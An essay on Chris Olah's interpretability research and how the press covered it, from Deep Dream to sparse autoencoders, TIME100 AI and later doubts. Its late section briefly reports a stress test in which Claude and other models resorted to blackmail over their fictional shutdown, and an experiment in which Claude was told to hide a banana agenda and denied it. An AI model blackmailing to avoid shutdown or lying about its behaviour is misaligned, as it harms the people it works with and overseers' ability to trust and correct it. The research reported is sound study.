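# Chris Olah's TIME100 AI listing and the press coverage of his interpretability research

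## Who Chris Olah is and how the press first covered his work, 2015 to 2023

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. He leads its research on what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. In September 2024 TIME magazine named him in TIME100 AI, its annual list of the 100 people it judges most influential in the field. By then, journalists had been covering his research for nine years. Most wrote about the research and mentioned him in passing. Several used the phrase "black box" to describe the problem he works on, though he tended not to use it in interviews.

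### Why a trained network is hard to understand

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, or "neurons", whose connection strengths are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. To train one to recognise pictures, engineers show it millions of examples and adjust the strengths slightly until its answers are right, as Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka explain in *Inceptionism* (2015). The engineers choose the layout of the neurons and the training procedure, but not what any one neuron learns to respond to.

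If someone wrote a cat detector by hand, some line of the code would deal with whiskers and another with tails, and a colleague could find them. A trained network contains only very long lists of numbers. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview, Olah gave the example of a neuron labelled mixed4c:447. The label marks the neuron's position and gives no hint that it responds to cars. People call such a system a black box because anyone can see its inputs and outputs but nobody understands what happens in between. This causes practical problems. Olah said in the same interview that testers can try a network only on cases they have thought of, and that a network can give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

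Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer a trained neural network into parts and steps that people can understand. On his website, Olah describes his job as "reverse engineering artificial neural networks into human understandable algorithms". He likes to compare neurons to the variables in a computer program and the connection strengths, or weights, to its instructions. In this analogy, once you know what the variables hold, you can start to read the instructions.

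His example for 80,000 Hours was how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects dog heads. One chain of neurons detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. At each step the two chains suppress each other, since a head can't face both ways, and at the end a neuron combines them and responds to a dog's head facing either way. Researchers who understand a piece of a network this well can write its weights by hand from scratch and put the piece back into the network. This is a demanding test of understanding, but the largest piece that Olah and his collaborators had carefully understood by 2021 had only about 50,000 adjustable numbers, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

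### Career

Olah, who has no degree, started as an intern at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, and became a research scientist there. He worked on Deep Dream and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and in 2017 he co-founded Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Who is Chris Olah?*, a Fortune profile, that he led the interpretability team at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020. His projects there included Circuits, which produced the dog-head example, and a study of neurons that respond to both pictures and words. He left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic.

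Sources disagree on whether Olah joined Google in 2014 or 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives 2015 and says he spent three years there. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, credited him with four years, which suggests he started in 2014. IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah*, an online encyclopedia entry and a weak source, also gives 2014. Olah corrected Wiblin's introduction on his part in Google's TensorFlow software, which he called very minor, but he didn't correct the four years, which makes 2014 slightly more likely. The June 2015 post by Mordvintsev and colleagues lists him as an intern, but his internship lasted two years, so the post fits either date.

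### Deep Dream, 2015

His first project to reach a wide public did so through its pictures. Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted to check what an image-recognition network had learned. Such a network normally takes a picture and produces a label, and they ran this process backwards. They started with random noise, picked a label such as "banana" and changed the image step by step so that the network scored it as more banana-like. This worked badly until they also required the image to share some statistics with real photographs, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels.

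The most useful result for research was probably the one for dumbbells. The images that the network most strongly classified as "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm, and the researchers guessed that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. A test on more photographs of the same kind could easily have missed this fault.

The famous pictures came from a variant of the method. The engineers fed in an ordinary photograph, chose one layer of the network, strengthened whatever that layer detected in the photograph, and repeated the step. A cloud that looked a little like a bird looked more like one after each pass, until a detailed bird appeared. Most of the training images showed animals, so animals appeared throughout the pictures.

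Google's post drew 2,324 comments, including one that read "Should I be scared?", according to KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net*. On 1 July 2015 the team released its code under the name DeepDream. On 11 December, Wired published Steven Levy's feature "Inside Deep Dreams: How Google Made Its Computers Go Crazy". Levy connected the pictures to the effort to find out what networks learn, and he named Olah among the people involved. The headline was misleading, because the computers were exaggerating as the engineers had set them to do. The researchers themselves, though, had described some of their images as dreams in the captions.

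Olah played a secondary part in Deep Dream and is the second of three authors on the post. In *A Google researcher looks into the mind of a computer*, the writer Arthur I. Miller credits the discovery to Alexander Mordvintsev, who had the idea in his Zurich apartment shortly after midnight on 18 May 2015. The MIT Press Reader's *DeepDream* recounts that Mordvintsev had come to Google as a computer vision specialist and joined a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results. Edge's essay *Imaging Deep Learning* welcomed the work for making learned systems less opaque and credited it to Mordvintsev "and co-authors". Olah kept working on the question after the pictures had become an art fashion.

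### From single neurons to a map, 2018 and 2019

By 2017 Olah and his colleagues at Google could generate an image of what a single neuron responds to, but they could not yet connect that neuron to the network's final answer. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) tried to make that connection in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Experts who asked which neurons were active used to get answers like "neuron 538 fired a little bit". The new method attached a picture to each neuron, so the answer became "the floppy ear detector fired". It then estimated how much the floppy ear raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Olah and Satyanarayan called it "almost a kind of MRI for neural networks". FlowingData, a data visualisation site, covered the work in a short notice, *What a neural network sees* (2018). It credited "folks from Google Brain" and began by saying that networks can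 feel like a black box because for most people they are one.

A year later, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced activation atlases in *Activation Atlas*, published in Distill on 6 March. Networks rarely use neurons alone, so looking at them one at a time misses how they work together. An atlas shows the common combinations. Carter and colleagues ran one million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activity at one randomly chosen spot in each. Each record was a list of perhaps 512 numbers that showed how strongly the neurons in one layer had fired. A standard algorithm arranged the million lists on a flat surface with similar ones close together. The researchers then laid a grid over the surface, averaged the lists in each square and generated an image for each average with the technique descended from Deep Dream.

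On the finished map, animal heads gradually give way to fur, then to legs and feet, and then to bare ground, beaches and water. Carter and colleagues caution that the map shows only the activations that the sampled photographs produced, and that a smooth path across the flat map may not be smooth in the original space, which has hundreds of dimensions.

The atlases also exposed the network's mistakes. Google's announcement, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), describes a map for "great white shark" that contained water, triangular fins and something like a baseball. The network apparently confused the ball's red stitching with a shark's open mouth. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark". OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that the network told woks from frying pans partly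 by the presence of noodles, and that putting noodles in the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time.

Two of the articles published the same day matter most here. Gregory Barber's piece in Wired, "Shark or Baseball? Inside the 'Black Box' of a Neural Network", linked Olah to the atlases and took its headline from the most striking example. That was fair, since the researchers featured the example themselves. But someone who read only the headline might think the network had mistaken a baseball for a shark, when it had relabeled a whale as a shark, a stranger and more informative result.

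James Vincent covered the atlases for The Verge, which presented them as a way to see how AI systems "think". His text also appears without his byline in gotcha!'s repost, *A new tool from Google and OpenAI lets us better see through*. In a careful article, Vincent called the work a step forward but not necessarily a huge breakthrough, and quoted Ramprasaath Selvaraju, a doctoral student who was not involved in it and found it "incredibly useful". To explain the method, he described the puzzling traces of steam locomotives in the map for "scuba diver". Shan Carter of Google told him that adding a picture of a locomotive made the network label a snorkeler as a scuba diver, because the curved metal resembles air tanks. Vincent also reported the sceptics' view that such shortcuts have little to do with how people understand the world. He made one technical error, using "weight" for the strength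 of a neuron's activity when the term applies to the connections between neurons.

A third report, VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases, a technique for visualizing AI decision-making*, was less accurate. It treats the million photographs as the network's training set, but the researchers had used them to sample the activity of an existing network.

Vincent described Carter as a lead researcher and Olah as someone "who also worked on the project". The paper likewise lists Carter first of five authors and Olah last. Last place often goes to a senior researcher in this field, but we can't tell from the order alone who did what. Olah did sign OpenAI's announcement, with Ludwig Schubert, and gave VentureBeat a phone interview.

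### Neurons that read, 2021 to 2023

In March 2021 OpenAI published a study of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Olah, who had left the company by then, told 80,000 Hours that the main finding was a neuron that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Neuroscientists had found similar cells in people. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) credited "researchers from OpenAI" and said the work let scientists "peer into the black box of computer vision".

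CLIP's mistake with an apple got more attention. It recognised the apple, but when someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it, CLIP labelled it an iPod. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the example had "blown up quite a bit" and that some people might be overrating it as a safety problem. He valued it because the researchers had used a claim about the network's insides to predict its behaviour, and the prediction was correct. He was also nervous about saying that these neurons stand for "concepts", although he found the word tempting. In April 2022 Mordechai Rorvig quoted him in a Quanta Magazine article about how AI processes language, the subject Olah had turned to at Anthropic.

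### Who says "black box"

The phrase "black box" comes mostly from people other than Olah. Wired put it in a headline, in quotation marks. Vincent wrote of "the black box of AI vision" in the text that gotcha! reposted, and VentureBeat began by noting that people often describe machine learning algorithms as "black boxes". Wiblin introduced the phrase in the podcast interviews, and 80,000 Hours used it again to advertise the episode.

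Olah was willing to use the phrase "black box" when he wanted attention, so journalists didn't impose it on him, though he didn't coin it. The post that he and Schubert signed for OpenAI on the day of the Wired and Verge articles contains it twice, first as a common criticism of neural networks and then in their own recruiting line: "Want to make neural networks not be a black box?"

When Olah describes his work himself, he usually asks a question about neural networks: "What's going on inside of them?" He said this to 80,000 Hours, and had said almost the same thing to VentureBeat two years earlier. He asked Wiblin's listeners to imagine that an alien organism had landed on Earth and could translate text and classify images. He said biologists would fight each other for the right to study it, and he found it strange that people were not as eager to study neural networks. Elsewhere he compared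 the work to anatomy and to the first microscopes. He gave a talk in February 2023 titled *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a title similar to the press headlines.

The black-box and anatomy metaphors suggest different kinds of progress. A box is either shut or open, so that metaphor encourages stories in which each new result opens it, whereas anatomy suggests studying one organ at a time over generations. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin suggested to Olah that researchers had gone from a black box to a machine they could redesign by hand, "or at least parts of it". Olah agreed but limited the claim to small chunks of a network, which he said researchers could more or less fully understand.

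## The 2024 breakthrough stories and the TIME100 AI listing

By 2024 Olah had moved from image networks to large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. On 21 May that year his team at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. The New York Times and Wired both covered the study the same day, and TIME drew on it for its entry on Olah in September. The accuracy of the three accounts depends mostly on how they describe one technical idea, the feature.

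### How dictionary learning works

Anthropic explains in its blog post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* that a concept is spread over many neurons and that each neuron helps to represent many concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study that the post accompanied, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for features, patterns of activity that each stand for one recognisable concept. They used dictionary learning, which breaks a network's activity into a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list.

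The method starts with the model's activity at one token, a word or piece of a word. Halfway through Claude's layers, this activity is a long list of numbers, x. A small extra network, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the list as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, a list of numbers the same length as x that stays the same whatever the model is reading. Each f is that feature's strength at this token and is never negative. The researchers choose n, the number of features, in advance, and b is a fixed offset.

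The autoencoder learns the directions, and a rule for computing the strengths, by working through a great many tokens and making the following total as small as it can on average. Here x̂ is the sum above, and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the real activity. The second part penalizes the strengths, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Since every active feature adds to the penalty, the autoencoder keeps nearly all strengths at zero. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its direction so that the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

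As an invented example of the arithmetic, suppose the activity consists of only three numbers, (3.0, 5.8, 2.4), and the offset b is zero. The dictionary has five features, each with a direction of length 1.

| Invented feature | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | (3.0, 4.0, 0) |
| San Francisco | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 | (0, 1.8, 2.4) |
| Recipes | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
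| Sarcasm | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Python code | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The two active features add up to exactly (3.0, 5.8, 2.4), and their strengths total 8. The other three features could have reproduced the same activity with strengths of 3.0, 5.8 and 2.4, but these total 11.2, so the penalty favours "bridge plus San Francisco". The dictionary can hold more features than the activity has numbers only because the features' directions overlap. For instance, the bridge and San Francisco directions both include the second number.

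### What the team found in Claude

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

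The autoencoder's features come without labels, so the researchers worked out what each one stood for by reading the texts that activated it most strongly. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well about a thousand examples fitted each description. One feature in the largest dictionary fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other bridges and landmarks. It also fired on the bridge's Wikipedia entry in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

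A feature could respond to the bridge without affecting Claude's behaviour. To check whether this one had an effect, the team used steering, which means turning a feature up or down by hand to see how the model's behaviour changes. In the invented example, if the bridge feature's highest observed strength were 5, steering it to ten times its maximum would mean setting it to 50, and the bridge would outweigh everything else in the sum. The researchers did this to the real feature at every token. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally explains that it has none, but in Anthropic's post the steered model answers, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

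Anthropic then put the steered model online for 24 hours so the public could try it (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*). When the software developer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

Some of the less famous experiments are better evidence. When the team amplified a feature for addition, Claude said that code multiplying 1 by 2 would give 3. Amplifying a feature for scam emails made it write one, which it would normally refuse to do. Amplifying a feature for flattery made it praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". These effects usually required raising a feature above the maximum strength the researchers had seen in ordinary text, and at around a hundred times that maximum the model broke down and repeated itself. The experiments therefore show that a feature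 can affect behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of how much it does so in normal use.

To study normal use, the team also gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each active feature in turn to see which ones mattered for the answer, Sacramento. The five that mattered most represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These closely resemble the steps a person would take. But Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked" and report that other prompts revealed no interesting steps.

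They are frank about other limits too:

- Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.
- The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding all the features this way would take more computing power than training Claude had.
- They had no agreed measure of whether a dictionary was a good one, a problem that fed later doubts about sparse autoencoders.
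- They could check that a feature's concept was present when it fired, but found it much harder to measure whether the feature fired every time the concept appeared.
- They had found features that might plausibly help with safety, and had not shown that any of them did.

### Roose and Levy, 21 May 2024

Kevin Roose's article in the New York Times had a modest headline, "A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious". The summary under it, preserved in a repost, was even more cautious: the researchers "claim to have found clues". Steven Levy, who had written about Deep Dream for Wired in 2015, had a bolder headline on his article, "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside" (Levy, 2024). The line below it made the weaker claim of having "caught a glimpse".

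Levy built his article around Olah. It opens with Olah's decade-long obsession with neural networks and the question he had asked interviewers for years, "What's going on inside of them?" Olah adds that not knowing "seems crazy". Roose starts with the public's problem, that nobody can explain why a chatbot gives a wrong answer, and introduces Olah about halfway through. In the text syndicated in the Deccan Herald as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, Olah says he hopes that features will turn arguments about bias, safety and autonomy into "more productive discourse".

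Levy used far more comparisons, likening the research to reading brain scans, combining letters into words, having a Rosetta Stone and performing brain surgery. The researchers had already used at least two of these. Olah and Satyanarayan compared their method to MRI in 2018, and Anthropic's post uses the comparison to letters and words. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated sheet for business customers, includes both comparisons.

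The comparison to letters is probably the most helpful of the four, because a letter means little alone and appears in many words, as a neuron does in many features. It fits less well because spelling depends on the order of the letters, while a feature depends on how much each neuron contributes. The comparison to brain surgery conveys that the team intervened as well as observed, but steering changes the model's activity while it runs and doesn't alter its learned connections. The Rosetta Stone is the weakest comparison, because it carried the same text in a language scholars could already read, and Templeton and colleagues had no such translation to work from.

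Both writers included caveats. Levy asked the team whether they had solved the black box and got a unanimous "no". He also reported reservations from David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University whose group does related research. Roose's outside expert, Jacob Andreas of MIT, had reviewed a summary of the work and called it a hopeful sign. Most of the caution in Roose's article comes from Olah, who told him that the largest models probably contain billions of features and that finding them all would be too expensive for all but the richest companies. Roose adds that even a complete list of features wouldn't explain how a model works, and that companies might not act on what they learned.

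The source of Roose's "roughly 10 million" features is not obvious. The nearest figure in the paper is the 12 million live features in the largest dictionary, so his number is reasonable. Anthropic's post gives only "millions", but GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* attributes the 10 million figure to the post, which suggests that GZERO took the number from the Times and credited it to the wrong source.

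A bigger problem is that any such number sounds like a count of Claude's ideas, when it depends heavily on the size of dictionary the researchers chose. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each covering something narrower. Roose also wrote that one feature was active "whenever" Claude was asked to talk about San Francisco. The team had evidence that features were specific, but "whenever" implies that the feature was reliably active, and they had found reliability hard to measure.

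Three days later, Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quoted the paper's admission that the team had no estimate of how many features exist "or how we'd know we got all of them". Axios also noted that someone could use the same controls to make a model more harmful.

### TIME's entry

Billy Perrigo's entry on Olah appeared on 5 September 2024 and is five short paragraphs long. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) places him under "Thinkers", a category that also includes Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy, Helen Toner and two of his Anthropic colleagues, Amanda Askell and Jan Leike. In *TIME reveals the 2024 TIME100 AI list highlighting key figures*, Wu (2024) counts 24 thinkers, 15 leaders, 25 innovators and 36 shapers.

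Perrigo calls Olah one of the pioneers of mechanistic interpretability and traces his career from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic. He doesn't mention that Olah has no degree. He writes of "seemingly impenetrable algorithms" rather than using the phrase "black box", which was in both of the May headlines.

He does write that Olah's team "made a breakthrough" in May, and links the words to Roose's article. Anthropic's post had called the result "a significant advance" and "an important milestone". Roose wrote that the researchers had announced "what they called a major breakthrough", so the word may have come from an interview. Roose attributed the judgement to the researchers, but TIME stated it as fact and cited his article. The TIME entry also opens with the statement that "until very recently" it was a truism that nobody understood the inner workings of neural networks, which a reader could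 easily take to mean that somebody now did.

Perrigo explains features as "groups of neurons" that correspond to concepts, and steering as turning those groups on or off. This is a fair first approximation, and Anthropic itself described the bridge feature as a "specific combination of neurons". But "groups" suggests separate sets. In the invented example, the bridge and San Francisco features share a number, so switching off the bridge's "group" would also disturb the San Francisco feature. Features in Claude overlap in the same way, with different weights in each pattern.

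Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the features were just individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The phrase "on or off" leaves out how strongly they had to activate the bridge feature, which they set to ten times its natural maximum.

Perrigo hedges on safety, calling steering "potentially" a tool for making AI less dangerous. He mentions a feature for recognising scam emails, though the team used it to show how to get Claude to write one. Olah is even more cautious in the closing quotation, saying that if researchers really understood these systems, which would take a lot of progress, they might be able to tell when models are actually safe, "or whether they just appear safe."

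Olah had talked about the limits of testing in 2021, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The contrast he drew in the magazine also appears in the paper's discussion section, which he wrote. There he hoped that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety" for models that appear safe in training, and warned readers against inferring too much from early results.

### How TIME chose the list, and its owner's interest

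TIME has published two short accounts of how it chose the list. In a letter, TIME (2024) says that Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed led the work, and that staff talked to their sources and asked people from the 2023 list for advice. Ninety-one of the hundred names were new. The press release, TIME (2024), adds that staff asked "industry leaders and dozens of expert sources" for nominations. Neither account gives criteria, a scoring method or reasons for choosing a particular person, so the listing is evidence of little more than that well-connected people in AI and TIME's journalists thought Olah important. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was on the 2023 list, but TIME doesn't say which people from that list it consulted.

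Perrigo's entry ends with a disclosure that Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic and that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns and co-chairs TIME. According to the press release, TIME also planned to hold talks later that month at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, and to hand out a special edition of the TIME100 AI issue there. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was to be among the speakers.

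There is no evidence that any of this helped Olah get onto the list, and his standing in the field is enough to explain his place. TIME was still right to print the disclosure, since a favourable profile of an Anthropic founder could benefit Anthropic, in which the magazine owner's business held a stake.

### One name and twenty-six authors

The paper has 26 authors, and Olah is listed second to last. According to its statement of contributions, Tom Henighan led the dictionary learning project, Shan Carter managed the interpretability team, Adly Templeton and Tom Conerly did much of the engineering that let the method run on such a large model, and Jack Lindsey led the steering experiments. Olah "gave high-level research guidance", wrote the introduction, the discussion and the survey of related work, helped write the section on safety, and identified the family of features for places.

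So Roose's description of him as the leader of the research team and Perrigo's phrase "Olah's team" are both defensible, but readers wouldn't learn from either that someone else led this project. This is partly because of the format, since a list of a hundred influential people has no room for a team of 26.

The words "Anthropic figured out a way" in the Wired headline also credit one company with a method that has a long history. Templeton and colleagues trace dictionary learning to a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used it to model how the brain's visual system might encode images. Zeyu Yun and others, including Yann LeCun, applied a version to language models in 2021. In 2023 two groups, one at Anthropic and one led by Hoagy Cunningham, showed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in language models. Cunningham had joined the Anthropic group by May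 2024.

Rival labs were working on the same problem. OpenAI had released sparse autoencoders for its older model GPT-2. Its researchers had also used one language model to explain the neurons of another, and Anthropic adapted this approach to label its features. Google DeepMind's team had proposed a way to stop the method's penalty from making feature strengths come out too low, a known fault. Bau and his collaborators had traced how features combine into larger mechanisms and had found patterns inside language models that represent whole functions. Anthropic's team compared its addition feature to these patterns.

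Roose briefly acknowledged that others had found similar things in smaller models. He called Anthropic's team "among the first" to try a full-size one, whereas the company had claimed "the first ever detailed look" in its post. In an essay on the field's history, Amodei credits Olah as "one of the first to attempt a truly systematic research program" of this kind, and admits that his own time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view. Perrigo makes about the same claim when he calls Olah "one of the pioneers", but he doesn't name any of the others in his entry.

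## How reporting turned to doubts about the research, 2025 and 2026

In 2024, the press reported that researchers had managed to look inside a language model. Over the next two years, magazine writers asked in long articles how much those researchers could really see. Meanwhile, researchers were arguing over the method behind the 2024 stories, and the press covered some of that argument.

### Three long articles

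Steven Levy returned to the subject in Wired in October 2025 with "Why AI Breaks Bad". The article describes a stress test in which Anthropic gave Claude a fictional scenario about its own demise, and Claude resorted to blackmail. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI did the same, according to Longreads' *Why AI Breaks Bad* (2025), a short recommendation of the article. In the passage Longreads reprints, Levy calls mechanistic interpretability a formerly obscure field that is suddenly "sizzling", then warns that models are improving much faster than the efforts to understand them. His 2024 article had opened with Olah's curiosity and reported a result, while this one presents the research as a remedy that may come too late.

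Gideon Lewis-Kraus spent months inside Anthropic for "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either", which the New Yorker published in February 2026. Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026) describes interpretability as "figuring out what the hell is going on here", which is close to how Olah had described it for years. But when Lewis-Kraus discussed the article on the radio show Fresh Air, in *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), he talked about Olah's colleagues Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey and didn't mention Olah.

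Batson had instructed Claude to steer every conversation towards bananas and never to admit it. When he asked why an explanation of quantum mechanics had turned to bananas, Claude wrote that it was coughing nervously and denied mentioning them, which reads like lying. Batson then opened an internal tool that displays the associations active inside the model. The tool showed some anxiety but also associations with playful performance, and Lewis-Kraus concluded that Claude had recognised a game.

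Lindsey inserted an unrelated idea, such as cheese, into a model's activity and then asked the model why cheese had come up. Earlier models reread the conversation and made up a reason. Newer ones could vaguely report that something odd had happened inside them, which Lindsey, a self-described sceptic, found "pretty spooky". Both experiments compare what a model writes with what happens inside it, so they are better evidence than a strange chat transcript. But the banana result depends on the accuracy of the tool's labels, and by 2026 researchers had reasons to distrust labels of this kind.

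The third article, by the freelance writer Oliver Whang, appeared in the New York Times Magazine in April 2026. It has circulated under two titles, "Why It's Crucial We Understand How A.I. 'Thinks'" and "We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem." Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology blogger, quotes it at length. Whang contrasts neural networks with Deep Blue, the chess computer whose designers programmed its methods explicitly, and suggests studying AI as a natural phenomenon, like galaxies or starfish. Olah had made a similar suggestion in 2021 with his comparison to an alien organism. Whang is gloomier about what such study can achieve, and writes that there may never be a complete account of why a model produces one word or one diagnosis rather than another.

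Whang also contrasts Olah's optimism in late 2023 with the disappointment that followed. Olah had reason to be optimistic. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, with Olah as last author, had used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a single-layer language model (*Towards Monosemanticity*). Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular retelling, describes a feature for "God" in a model of only 512 neurons. It also recalls high spirits and tens of millions of dollars going into the field.

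The mood changed more gradually than this contrast suggests, at least for Olah. In July 2024, he published a note called "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), two months after the Claude 3 Sonnet study and eight months before the best-known negative result.

### The doubts about sparse autoencoders

That result came in March 2025 from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda runs. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a job that people wanted done anyway. The job was to spot harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, including prompts disguised by "jailbreaks", wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards.

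They compared two kinds of detector. The first, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the model's activity x by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x + c

The weights w and the constant c come from training on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The second kind ignores x and uses the strengths of a few autoencoder features:

score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ + c

The team trained both detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on about 3,900 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. If the features were the concepts the model really uses, a detector built from a handful of them should have ignored accidental patterns in the training prompts and done better on the new ones.

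The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, whereas a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of x instead of x itself, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding useful information.

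Smith and colleagues also complained that a feature's weak activations often don't seem to fit its label. Another problem they raised was "absorption", in which a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. In an invented example, a general feature for bridges might fail to activate on the Golden Gate because that bridge has its own feature, so anyone using the general feature to find bridges would miss it. The team gave fundamental work on the method lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

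Others found similar weaknesses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed that simple baselines matched several of the method's apparent successes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested the method on artificial data built with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues had reported at least 65% of variance explained for Claude 3 Sonnet, but such a figure evidently can't show that a dictionary has found the right features.

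The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that, unlike probes, they don't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Training a probe to detect harmful prompts means first collecting and labelling thousands of them, whereas Olah hoped to catch problems that nobody had thought to test for. Smith and colleagues still value the method for this kind of exploration. In their own project, features revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have relied on that difference. But in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, simpler methods found such flaws about as well. Smith and colleagues also allow that Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder's failure to find one would not be a flaw.

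The 2024 steering results still hold, because turning up the bridge feature did change Claude's answers. The claim that the dictionary lists the concepts Claude actually uses is now less well supported. Nanda thinks the attempt at full understanding has gone badly, but that models are more interpretable than he had feared. His team argues that an approximate understanding may be enough to debug a strange failure or to check whether a model is only pretending to be aligned.

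### Are models too complex to decode?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went much further in May 2025. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, they argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. A modern model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain the model's behaviour, they reason, the model could probably be far smaller. So any explanation short enough to read has to leave things out, starting with the rare cases, where safety failures often arise.

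Hendrycks and Hiscott also list past disappointments, beginning with the 2015 work behind Deep Dream. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did a single task. The parts the team identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent".

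Complexity is a strong argument against hoping for a complete explanation, but a weaker one against partial explanations. Nobody can summarise a human body in a paragraph either, yet doctors know what the heart does and can often tell when it is failing.

"Roughly nonexistent" is also too harsh. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) covered new Anthropic research as a breakthrough. Claude had sometimes said it had done a calculation as part of its reasoning, but Batson told the magazine that his team's techniques found "no evidence at all" that it had. A test of Claude's written answers could not have shown this. However, incomplete tools could miss a calculation that did happen.

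Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks works on it, so he has a stake in the comparison. The two approaches are closer than the essay implies, because a feature in Anthropic's sense is also a pattern across many neurons. The main difference is that researchers in representation engineering typically choose the concept first. DeepMind's result supports Hendrycks on this point, since the winning probe started from a chosen concept.

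Hendrycks and Hiscott write in the AI Frontiers version of the essay that DeepMind's researchers were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, but in the Substack copy they replace this with mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The AI Frontiers version is correct, since Smith and colleagues planned to move to other interpretability work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Someone who read only the Substack copy would think that a leading laboratory had given up on Olah's field.

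### The return to single neurons

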